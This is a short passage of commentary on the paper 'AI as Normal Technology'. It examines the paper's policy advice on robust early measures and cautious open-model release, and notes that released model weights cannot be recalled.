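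Yet much of the advice in "AI as Normal Technology" suits someone who is very unsure of their forecasts. The paper recommends that governments begin with measures that help whether or not its forecasts hold, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. It supports pursuing open models only "cautiously", while governments become better prepared to change course if AI develops differently. Planning to change course is sensible for most policies, because a legislature can repeal them. It works less well for open models, because a government can ban further releases but can't recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
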